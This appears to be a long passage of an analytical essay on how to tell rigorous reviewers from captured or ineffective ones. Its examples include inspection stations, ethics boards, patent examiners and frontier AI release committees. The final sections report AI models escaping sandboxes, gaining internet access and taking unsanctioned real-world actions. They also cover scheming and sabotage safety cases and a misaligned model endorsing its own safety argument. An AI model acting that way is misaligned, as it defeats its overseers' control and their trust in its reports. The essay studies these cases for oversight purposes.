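None of this rules out capture at any real agency, and Carpenter notes that political influence could add to the advantages of familiarity. He suggests ways to tell the explanations apart. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, that advantage should shrink or disappear after an analyst accounts for how many products each firm has submitted before. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture producers' influence should matter more.

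An evaluator who suspects capture needs evidence of the reviewer's reasons, such as internal emails, or of a change in its decisions when its interests change. Submitting the same application under a famous name and an unknown one would not be enough to show capture, because even the unbiased agency in Carpenter's model would treat the two differently. More problems with large firms' products after approval would not be enough either. That agency accepts a slightly higher estimated danger from a familiar firm because it has less to learn by waiting.

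### Making a fair comparison

Comparing pass rates is fair only if the reviewers receive similar cases. In 1994, Japanese panels of three judges acquitted in 1.2 per cent of cases, and judges sitting alone in 0.09 per cent. The law assigns the most serious cases to panels, and single judges can transfer difficult ones to them, so the difference doesn't mean that single judges were more lenient towards prosecutors.

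Random assignment solves this problem because it gives each reviewer about the same share of sound cases, so a lasting difference in pass rates must come from their error rates. When most cases are sound, a small difference in pass rates can reflect a large difference in quality. Suppose 95 per cent of cases are sound, and one reviewer approves 99 per cent of cases while another approves 96 per cent. If both wrongly refuse sound cases equally often, the first reviewer's approval rate for unsound cases is 60 percentage points higher (0.03 / 0.05).

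But the stricter reviewer may be making more mistakes. If the two have the same miss rate, the same gap means the stricter one wrongly refuses about 3 more sound cases in every 100. Independent experts would have to re-examine the refusals to find out which explanation is right. The comparison also needs many cases. If each reviewer had decided only 200, these pass rates would mean 2 and 8 refusals, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

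Sending the same case to several reviewers, as GAO did with its invented gel, removes differences between cases. This method needs fewer cases, but reviewers who miss the same problem will still agree.

When an evaluator can arrange neither, an outside event may change a reviewer's incentives while the cases stay much the same. One example is the arrival of a competitor, and vehicle inspections provide unusually good data on it.

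### Competition between inspection stations

New York licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. Most drivers want a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010, and 93 per cent ended in a pass.

Failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. The test itself brought in only $11 or $27, depending on the area, but Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairs for one popular model were worth over $2,200 a year, with gross margins of about half. A drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of keeping all of that business would cost the garage about $55 a year in gross profit.

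The pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional station within a fifth of a mile, equivalent to passing one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail. Adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the area and the year raised the estimate to 0.09 points. Because busy districts differ from quiet ones in many ways, Bennett and colleagues checked whether the effect was larger where garages had more reason or opportunity to cheat.

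| Group | Change in pass rate per nearby competitor |
|---|---|
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, which were easier to pass falsely | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Established stations | +0.07 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | About zero |
| Other cars | +0.11 points |

This pattern is much better evidence of leniency than the average alone. Differences in the cars' condition could explain higher pass rates in busy districts, but not easily why the increase stopped at the model year when the rules made cheating harder. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell rather than rose with the number of neighbouring stations. The fall suggests that busy and quiet districts also differed in other ways.

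The evidence also points to captured rather than ineffective review. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rates of their new garages, though their skill would not have changed to match each new employer.

Even so, 0.07 points is a very small effect. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue that New York's stations already faced so much competition that one more competitor made little difference. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and about half the areas had only one. Using over 15 million inspections of older vehicles, they compared results for the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor entered.

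After a competitor arrived, a car's chance of passing the full inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so the share of cars rejected fell by about half. The largest increases came in areas that previously had only one firm. Nearby monitors recorded about 20 per cent more air pollution, so cleaner cars can't easily explain the higher pass rate. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents, perhaps because drivers learned of faults even when their cars passed.

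Pass rates began rising at least six months before the new competitors opened. Firms knew about a year ahead that a rival was coming, so they may have been building a reputation for easy passes. But the government had added competitors mainly where the number of vehicles was growing, so some other change in those areas could also explain the early rise.

When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they found almost no effect, even though emissions readings there clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Comparing reviewers who all face the same pressure can therefore make that pressure look harmless. Clarke's comparison of courts that hear only one side has a similar weakness.

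The April 2026 draft argued that the only way to solve the problem was to give each area to a single firm. The abstract of *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), another version of the paper, claims more cautiously that doing so reduces approval rates. A single firm has no rival to lose customers to, but it could still be careless. Lower approval rates are an improvement only if the additional refusals are correct, which is why the pollution data matter.

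A change in the standard can also be revealing. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners might have repaired some of them in advance, but so many immediate passes are a good reason to retest a sample.

### Review shopping

Review shopping means taking a case to several reviewers and using the one that approves it. This gives a lenient reviewer more business and can raise its pass rate, because submitters bring it cases whose faults it tends to overlook.

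Suppose two ethics boards each receive 500 plans, of which 450 are sound, 25 have faulty consent forms and 25 have dangerous doses. Neither board refuses a sound plan, and both catch every faulty form. The strict board also catches every dangerous dose, but the lenient one catches none. Researchers whose plans have dangerous doses then learn the difference and all submit to the lenient board.

| | Strict board | Lenient board |
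|---|---|---|
| Plans decided before shopping | 500 | 500 |
| Pass rate before shopping | 90% | 95% |
| Unsound approvals before shopping | 0 | 25 |
| Plans decided after shopping | 475 | 525 |
| Pass rate after shopping | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Unsound approvals after shopping | 0 | 50 |

The gap in pass rates almost disappears, although the boards differ as much as before and twice as many dangerous plans go ahead. The lenient board also collects more fees. An evaluator comparing the two pass rates would conclude that it hardly matters which board a researcher uses. Tracking individual plans between boards would reveal the problem, but only if somebody kept the necessary records.

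Commercial ethics boards had good reason to please researchers. At the 2009 hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce discussed a Coast IRB coupon for a free review, which invited researchers to "coast through your next study". Coast's board usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a plan, and the company sent prospective customers a testimonial praising its speed. A research coordinator who had sent a real plan to GAO's fictitious board cited its low price and quick turnaround as the reasons for choosing it.

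An honest researcher with a sound plan would also want a fast review at a low price, so offering one is not the same as being lenient. But a board that competes on speed and price has less time and money for reading. Coast's coupon is therefore evidence about its incentives, and we can learn about its judgement from its approval of the gel.

### The disclosure rule that the FDA abandoned

In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported hearing of "a few situations" in which researchers who disliked one board's review had switched to another board without telling it about the first review. The inspector general objected only to keeping the new board uninformed, not to seeking a second opinion, and recommended that researchers and companies disclose earlier reviews.

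The FDA responded with an advance notice, *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), asking whether it should propose such a rule. The notice raised several practical difficulties:

- If researchers disclosed only refusals, a second board might assume that the first had been right. If they disclosed approvals too, it might simply follow a board with a famous name.
- Boards did not generally have to record their reasons for approving a study, so a second board might be unable to judge the first one's decision.
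- A request for major changes, or even for another round of review, could count as unfavourable, so the rule would have to define the term.
- The FDA would struggle to detect violations if it did not know about the earlier review itself.

In *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), the FDA withdrew the idea of a rule on review shopping. It had received 55 comments, most from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice and did not consider it a significant problem. Many worried that exchanging information would add to boards' work and delay studies without protecting participants any better. The federal office that oversees government-funded research had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not occur or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

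The concerns about workload were reasonable, but the lack of first-hand knowledge was weak evidence that shopping was rare. Shopping works best when the second board doesn't know about the first, so most board members would be unaware of it whether it was rare or common. The FDA was also poorly placed to count cases. Three years later, the FDA (2009) acknowledged it had never compiled a comprehensive list of the boards reviewing studies under its rules. At the hearing that year, Coast's chief executive said his company had been at the forefront of documenting the need for improvements on shopping.

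As a modest first step, the FDA could have measured the problem without requiring boards to exchange information. It could have drawn a random sample of approved studies and asked each company, with a penalty for false answers, to list every board that had seen the plan. If a sample of just 300 studies had shown no earlier refusals or withdrawals, and the companies had told the truth, the FDA could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such shopping was below about 1 per cent.

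## Combining the evidence

By this stage an evaluator will have several kinds of evidence about a reviewer, none of it conclusive and some of it probably contradictory. The table shows what each kind should look like under the three explanations of a high pass rate, how easily someone could distort it, and what resources it takes to collect.

| Evidence | Rigorous review | Captured review | Ineffective review | Ease of distortion | Cost |
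|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals | Some follow serious objections | Few follow objections, especially among valuable clients | Few follow objections | Easy, since the reviewer's office keeps the log | Low |
| Graded revisions | Real faults repaired, or few revisions because cases arrive sound | Mostly wording | Mostly wording and paperwork | Easy to stage, but grading exposes much of it | Moderate |
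| Planted defects | Most caught | Missed or excused when refusal would lose business | Missed whoever the submitter is | Hard, unless reviewers recognise the tests | Moderate to high |
| Back-checks | Few unsound approvals | Unsound approvals concentrated where refusal costs most | Unsound approvals spread across submitters | Hard, if random and unannounced | High if someone must measure again |
| Later outcomes | Few foreseeable failures | More foreseeable failures | More foreseeable failures | Fairly easy, since submitters often report the harm | Low, but slow |
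| Incentives | Refusal usually costs the reviewer little | Refusal costs the reviewer a lot | No clear pattern | Contracts are hard to hide, informal pressure is not | Low |

The columns for captured and ineffective review are often nearly the same. The two usually differ in whose cases the reviewer gets wrong, so an evaluator should record who submitted each case as well as whether the reviewer got it right.

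### Two boards with the same pass rate

Suppose two ethics boards, North and South, each approve 98 per cent of the plans they decide on. An evaluator starts by assuming that each board's review is equally likely to be rigorous or poor, where "poor" means captured or ineffective.

*Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) explains that a likelihood ratio is a valid measure of evidence only if the two hypotheses exclude each other and leave no third possibility. The evaluator therefore has to combine captured and ineffective review into a single alternative to rigorous review. Suppose the chance that a board refuses an important client's plan over a missing signature is 10 per cent under rigorous review, 2 per cent under captured review and 25 per cent under ineffective review. A refusal then favours rigorous over captured review by 5 to 1.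 But if the evaluator had given the three explanations probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the refusal lowers the probability of rigorous review to about 43 per cent, because a refusal is even more likely under ineffective review.

The evaluator then collects three kinds of evidence about North and South. Every likelihood ratio below is an assumption or follows from one.

- **Graded revisions.** Outside experts compare the first and final versions of 60 revised plans from each board. North had repaired serious faults of several kinds, while South had repaired only consent forms. The evaluator assumes that a rigorous board is 3 times as likely as a poor one to produce North's result, and twice as likely to produce South's.
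- **Planted defects.** Each board receives five plans with one defect each. North catches four and South catches two, both in consent forms. If a rigorous board catches 80 per cent of such defects and a poor one 40 per cent, the result is about 5 to 1 in North's favour and 7 to 1 against South.
- **Back-checks.** Independent reviewers re-check 20 random approvals from each board, and find no unsound plans at North and one at South. If 1 per cent of a rigorous board's approvals are unsound and 8 per cent of a poor one's, this is about 4 to 1 in North's favour and 2 to 1 against South.

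Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 60 to 1 that North is rigorous, a probability of about 98 per cent. The odds against South being rigorous are 7 to 1, which leaves a 12.5 per cent chance that it is. The next table shows the final odds if the evaluator overestimated the evidence and each ratio should be half as large, so that 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1 in the same direction.

| Evidence | North: assumed ratio | North: final odds if halved | South: assumed ratio | South: final odds if halved |
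|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded revisions | 3 to 1 for | 30 to 1 for | 2 to 1 for | 14 to 1 against |
| Planted defects | 5 to 1 for | 30 to 1 for | 7 to 1 against | 3.5 to 1 against |
| Back-checks | 4 to 1 for | 30 to 1 for | 2 to 1 against | 3.5 to 1 against |
| All three together | 60 to 1 for | 7.5 to 1 for | 7 to 1 against | 3.5 to 1 against |

If all three ratios are halved, North still looks rigorous, with a probability of 88 per cent. South still looks poor, but a 22 per cent chance that it is rigorous is too high to justify closing it. Testing South with five more planted defects would help. If it again caught two, the original odds against it would rise to about 49 to 1, and if it caught four, they would fall to about 1.4 to 1.

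The starting odds matter as much as any of the ratios. An evaluator who started at 10 to 1 against North would finish at only 6 to 1 in its favour. Fenton and Neil give a more extreme case, in which a DNA match favours the prosecution by 10 million to 1. If any of 60 million other people could have left the DNA, the odds are still 6 to 1 that someone other than the defendant left it.

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly under different terms, which suggests a way for the evaluator to test whether South is captured or ineffective. Someone other than a client could pay South's members to read disguised versions of the three plans whose defects they missed. If they find the dangerous doses this time, they probably had the skill all along and something else led them to approve the plans. If they miss the doses again, they probably lack the skill.

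Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, objects that analysing a full legal case this way is not feasible and that assigning numbers to the probabilities raises serious problems. The objection applies here too, and nobody should quote North's 60 to 1 as a measurement. But an evaluator who avoids numbers still has to decide how much each piece of evidence counts, and critics will find it harder to see where they disagree. Written numbers let them see that each of the three ratios would have to be about four times too high before North's odds fell back to even.

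### Records that share a source

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once we know whether the board is rigorous, one result does not make another more or less likely. In Fenton and Neil's example, a DNA match favours the prosecution by 100 to 1 and an eyewitness favours it by 5 to 1, so together they favour it by 500 to 1. But if the witness knew about the match before identifying the suspect, the identification favours it by only 3 to 1, and the total falls to 300 to 1.

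Revisions and withdrawals logged by the same office can be much more closely connected than that. Suppose a rigorous board has a 90 per cent chance of an impressive revision log and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of an impressive withdrawal log. A poor board's logs look impressive only if its office exaggerates, which happens 30 per cent of the time and affects both logs. Each log alone favours rigour by 3 to 1, so multiplying would give 9 to 1, but the correct figure is 0.81 / 0.30, or 2.7 to 1. The second impressive log slightly weakens the case for rigour, because a rigorous board would sometimes have only one.

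Dependence can also make unfavourable evidence stronger. If Fenton and Neil's witness knows about the match and still does not recognise the suspect, the combined evidence falls from 100 to 1 to about 14 to 1. If the witness had not heard about the match, it would fall only to about 56 to 1. Similarly, a board's own log deserves more weight when it records few useful changes, because the office had an incentive to record more.

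Readers can reasonably treat the three results for North and South as independent if different people graded the revisions, planted the defects and re-checked the approvals. If one expert did all three jobs, any danger that expert didn't know about would be missing from every result.

The University of Dundee's *Combining evidence*, a guide for forensic scientists, recommends drawing a diagram of how the pieces of evidence depend on one another before calculating anything. An evaluator of a review body can list who produced each record and what they already knew, then assign one joint ratio to records with the same author. This is worth doing on paper because, in experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019), many people counted the same information twice when it reached them through several channels.

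### When reviewers try to look strict

Suppose a board receives 1,000 plans, 50 of them unsound. It refuses 20 of the unsound plans and approves everything else, so its pass rate is 98 per cent. After criticism, it also refuses 30 harmless plans. The pass rate drops to 95 per cent, but the same 30 unsound plans still go ahead.

The extra refusals also hide the board's earlier failure. An evaluator who knew that 50 plans were unsound could have shown from the original 20 refusals that the board missed at least 60 per cent of the unsound plans. With 50 refusals, the evaluator could not show that it missed any. Revisions are even easier to stage, since any request to reword a paragraph adds to the count.

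The US Patent and Trademark Office has faced pressure in both directions. A wrongly granted patent can block competitors, and a wrongful refusal deprives an inventor of protection. *Patent Office Cohorts* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) describes how a government inspector used the office's own back-checks in 1990 to criticise its error rate. Management responded by proposing to abolish the unit that did the back-checks and to measure quality by asking applicants how satisfied they were. By 1996 the unit was checking 2 per cent of approvals, half of what the office had said it needed for valid results.

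From late 2003 the office instead expanded second reviews of approved applications and more than doubled the number of staff whose main job was checking examiners' work. According to Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice*, the measured error rate among approvals fell from 5.3 per cent in 2004 to 4.6 per cent in 2005, and kept falling for three more years. But by 2007 examiners were granting only 44 per cent of applications, a far smaller share than in the late 1990s. Their union's president said they had become "fearful of allowing" applications, because an approval could get them into trouble with the quality reviewers.

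In August 2009 a new director, David Kappos, emailed the examiners to correct this, writing that "patent quality does not equal rejection" (Patently-O, *Director Kappos*, 2009). The office soon abolished the mandatory second reviews. Even so, the stricter period seems to have had a lasting effect on the examiners hired during it. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners hired in 1993 had a grant rate about 11 percentage points higher than those hired in the late 2000s, after adjusting for experience, the year of the decision and features of the applications.

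Frakes and Wasserman do not try to decide which period had the right grant rate. Some of the extra refusals were probably correct, since many people thought the office had been granting too many invalid patents. The falling error rate can't show which grant rate was right, because it covers only approvals and would also fall if examiners refused every doubtful application.

Refusal rates are a poor guide to quality within the patent office too. IPWatchdog's *Is there a Systematic Denial of Due Process at the USPTO?* (2012) compares units that examine different kinds of invention. One approved 5.9 per cent of applications and another 43.2 per cent, but the appeals board reversed their refusals at almost the same rate, in 63.6 and 63.2 per cent of appeals. Applicants choose which refusals to appeal, so these figures overstate how often the examiners were wrong. Even so, they are no evidence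 that the unit with the much higher refusal rate was more careful.

A change in behaviour under observation is similarly ambiguous. Patent Progress, an advocacy blog, reports that examiners' approval rate per action dropped from about 32.5 to 27.5 per cent during an assessment that affected them personally, then recovered. The blog attributes the drop to better examination, but nervous examiners would produce the same pattern. Rechecking the refusals from that period would help show which explanation is right.

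The patent office now checks refusals as well as approvals. The USPTO's *Quality metrics* describes random reviews of both, covering about 12,000 pieces of examiners' work a year, with no targets or incentives attached to the number of faults found. Russell reports in *The Illusion of Quality at the USPTO* that about 25 per cent of the actions reviewed in 2021 contained an improper rejection. The share of inventions wrongly refused must be lower, because an action is counted even if only one part of the application was wrongly rejected, and many of the rejections are not final. Even so, checking only approvals would have missed all of these mistakes.

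Withdrawals are just as easy to distort. In December 2022 the British prime minister promised to clear a backlog of old asylum claims within a year, and the Home Office counted withdrawn claims as outcomes. Neal (2024), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that withdrawals made up 22 per cent of all decisions since June 2022. Lawyers and charities described officials withdrawing claims because claimants had not returned questionnaires that they had never received. Neal could not say how many withdrawals were mistaken, because the department had formally checked the quality of only one between January and October 2023. An evaluator who assumed that withdrawn claims were weak would have credited the department with catches that it may never have made.

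### What a review body should publish

A review body can publish the outcome at each stage with very little effort. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), which checks the evidence behind proposed British regulations, reported that 95 per cent of 122 assessments passed after its scrutiny and that 6 failed. It also reported that only 70 per cent were good enough when departments first submitted them, and that 28 per cent received an initial notice of concern. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board also reports quality at first and second submission.

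According to the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026), only 41 per cent of the assessments the council reviewed in 2025 were acceptable. The fairer British comparison is probably the 70 per cent for first submissions, because the Swedish council is only now planning to make early reviews and requests for resubmission a main part of its work. Using the British 95 per cent instead would probably exaggerate how strict the Swedish reviewers are. The gap between 41 and 70 per cent could come from stricter reviewers or weaker assessments in Sweden.

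Stage-by-stage figures describe what a reviewer did without showing whether it was right. The smallest useful annual disclosure therefore has two parts:

1. The outcome of every case opened that year, counted from the first version that staff read: approved unchanged, approved after changes, refused, withdrawn before or after an objection, or still open.
2. The result of an independent re-check of randomly chosen approvals and refusals, with the number checked and the number that the second reviewers would have decided differently.

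The sample can be small. If 59 randomly chosen approvals are all found to be sound, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of approvals are unsound, as long as the second reviewers are reliable. Checking every approval would be better, but the patent office found that reviews on that scale took too many resources to sustain. A committee with five cases a year could have all of them re-checked and publish a running total, since one year's results would prove little. Graded revisions and planted defects would add a lot, but the body can introduce them later.

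Many bodies publish only a list of approvals, from which an evaluator can't calculate even a pass rate. Such lists tend to reassure people more than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and many recipients were not sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) similarly reports that many people form beliefs as if the information they can't see did not exist.

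A reviewer's silence about the fuller figures is some evidence against it, but usually not much. Suppose 60 per cent of rigorous bodies would publish them and 20 per cent of poor ones would. A poor body is then twice as likely to stay silent, so silence lowers the probability that a body is rigorous from, say, one in two to one in three. If secrecy laws forbid publication, or no body in the field publishes such figures, rigorous and poor bodies are about equally likely to stay silent, and the evaluator learns almost nothing. A body that has the figures and refuses a direct request for them deserves more suspicion.

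An evaluator can use a list of approvals to find submitters and ask them for any letters in which a reviewer raised objections. Submitters keep these letters, and some will share them. If 20 submitters chosen at random from the list all share their files, and none has a letter with a substantive objection, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of approved cases drew one. The review body should then be able to explain why so many cases arrived with nothing to correct.

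## What is known about approvals of frontier AI

Outsiders can't calculate a pass rate for the leading AI developers, because the companies don't publish how many models they consider for release or for use by their own staff. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, including Model 2.

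Suppose a developer trains 40 versions in a year. Its teams propose 6 for staff use and get approval for 5, then propose 3 of those 5 for release and get approval for all 3. The pass rate is 83 per cent for staff use and 100 per cent for release, yet only 7.5 per cent of the versions reach the public. The company could truthfully quote whichever figure suited it.

Model 2 is hard to place in such a count because, if nobody proposed releasing it, no reviewer refused it. The blogger thezvi (2026) suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model might be specialised for internal work, that Anthropic might think it too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might fear it would speed up competitors. An evaluator could credit a safety review with the decision not to release it only if danger was the reason.

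### Who can stop a model

OpenAI reviews a model before staff use it and again before release, and its leaders make the final decision. Its November 2026 account describes different safeguards for each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and trains them without a live internet connection. For staff use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse by the public. A central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which makes a refusal enforceable. An evaluator also needs to know who would give the order and on what evidence.

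OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also covers models that the company does not plan to release. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, one level above "High", OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's review of models before internal use. It also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, assesses the company's misalignment argument. Claude may well catch gaps in the reasoning, but its approval would be least reliable in the most important case, when Claude is misaligned, because it might then endorse a false argument that it is safe.

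Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, can request an outside review of the report. It had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report, although METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later reviewed two sections.

Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that, under the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold, that result also clears the models the company develops before the next round of tests. Those models can therefore pass without being tested themselves. The safety of this approach depends on how much capabilities can rise between tests.

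### Delays, pauses and a restricted release

The clearest public example of a review changing a release is Astra, an OpenAI model. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026 after finding that the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned a broad release, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first.

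The restriction counts as a change in risk on the scale for grading revisions, because it limited who could use the dangerous abilities. The company imposed it before release, in response to its own tests. An evaluator would still need the dated correspondence to credit the Safety Advisory Group, since the product team might have planned the restriction before the group asked for anything.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to eWeek, the pause included the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced new safeguards that day, citing both the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI later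 disclosed that it had paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Both pauses began after a model had escaped its containment. They are good evidence that OpenAI will stop expensive work after an incident, but weaker evidence about its reviews, because someone had allowed those runs to go ahead. An evaluator should record the escapes as later outcomes and ask to see the file on each run as it stood the day before the escape.

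Anthropic concluded on 14 August that its most capable models did not need a pause, provided that developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It did delay a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security, a spokesperson told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The companies were dealing with different models and incidents, so this contrast doesn't show that OpenAI is stricter. However, Fortune (2026) notes that models in internal tests at both companies had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world.

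Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. The companies have so far held these models back, so the doubts are not evidence that either company approved an unsound release. If either company does release one of these models, outsiders can ask what changed after November.

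A developer that holds a model back from release must still decide whether staff should use it. The sources told Mills that these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. An evaluator should therefore treat approval for staff use as a separate decision, with its own refusals and misses.

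Some of the sources also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. These people were in a position to know, and their fear amounts to an allegation of capture. But anonymous sources who speak to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues, so an outside assessor could interview a random sample of staff in confidence and ask whether they had seen leaders overrule a safety objection.

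### Why a release committee might rarely refuse

Submitting a model to an internal committee costs a developer very little compared with the revenue from a leading product. Under the cost-benefit threshold described earlier, the effort of applying would deter developers only from submitting models with almost no chance of approval, so a low refusal rate needs another explanation.

Early consultation could explain a high approval rate. If safety staff work alongside developers for months, a team can learn in March that its safeguards are too weak and fix them before the committee meets in June. Both sides may know the decision well before the meeting, just as the government often knew in advance what the surveillance court would decide.

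But the government had learned to predict that court from tens of thousands of requests. An AI company makes only a few major release decisions a year, often about models with new abilities, and its standards keep changing. Anthropic's August report used updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was rewriting its own rules that month. Such developers are likely to sometimes misjudge what a rigorous committee will accept. If a committee had never disagreed with a product team at the final stage, early consultation alone probably wouldn't explain it.

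The rewards for approval are unusually large. In September both companies were preparing stock market listings that might break records, and Anthropic has since gone public. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic told Fortune that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear can influence even reviewers who would not be swayed by money. A reviewer who believes a more careless company is about to release a similar model may approve a model that falls short of the standard because approval seems safer.

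Competition can also change the standard for approval. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed. Under such a rule, a rival's release can make a previously unacceptable submission acceptable, although the model is just as dangerous. Risk could therefore rise even if reviewers approved only submissions that met the standard.

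### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives an idea of what an outside re-check involves. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. There was little other contact, so the team worked mostly from published documents.

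The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has two steps. The first is that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and enough situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances). The second is that the model lacks at least one of these. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either is enough. But if severe harm doesn't require expert stealth, the stealth tests can't rule it out, however well the company ran them, and the argument must rely on situational awareness alone.

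The reviewers disputed the first step with two counterexamples, the CrowdStrike outage and a 2012 software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. Knight Capital's faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. That loss is well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

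Both events were accidents. They show that someone with privileged access can do great damage without hiding anything, but they don't show that Gemini had such access. The safety case also left Gemini's access unclear. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or whether the term included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

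*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists further gaps:

- The company claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its support as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.
- It did not define the system. The argument might have covered the language model alone, or also its tools, memory and guardrails.
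- It did not explain what would make the safety case expire, although developers are actively improving some of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on.
- It did not publish the analysis of hazards that would normally accompany a safety case in other industries.

The reviewers also praised the case for its clear structure, thoughtful tests and unusual openness. Some of the gaps may exist only in the published version, since Google might have a full hazard analysis that it kept private. The reviewers had too little contact with Google to know whether it had done one.

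It is unclear whether the safety case informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, which limits what can be inferred from its gaps. If the company relied on the case, its internal reviewers either missed the gaps or accepted them. If the case was only exploratory research, its gaps are not evidence about the deployment decision. Google DeepMind could settle this by saying whether it relied on the case.

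### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much more contact with the developer it reviews. METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Two METR reviews from the spring of 2026 graded Anthropic's individual claims about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the risk that the model would automate dangerous research and development.

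The table counts the grades in the updated version of each review.

| | Sabotage | Automated R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 15 | 5 |
| METR agreed | 10 | 4 |
| METR mostly agreed | 4 | 0 |
| METR was uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| METR disagreed | 0 | 0 |
| Claims with significant problems in the reasoning | 7 | 3 |

METR rejected none of the 20 claims but found significant problems in the reasoning behind half of them. It reserved the grade "critical" for problems serious enough to make it reject a main conclusion, and gave that grade in neither review. Both reviews ended in approval, so a count of overall verdicts would miss the problems METR found.

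The review of automated R&D shows how much such a count can leave out. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and the model's public record supported the same conclusion. Reviewers rarely say so directly what they would have concluded from the submission alone.

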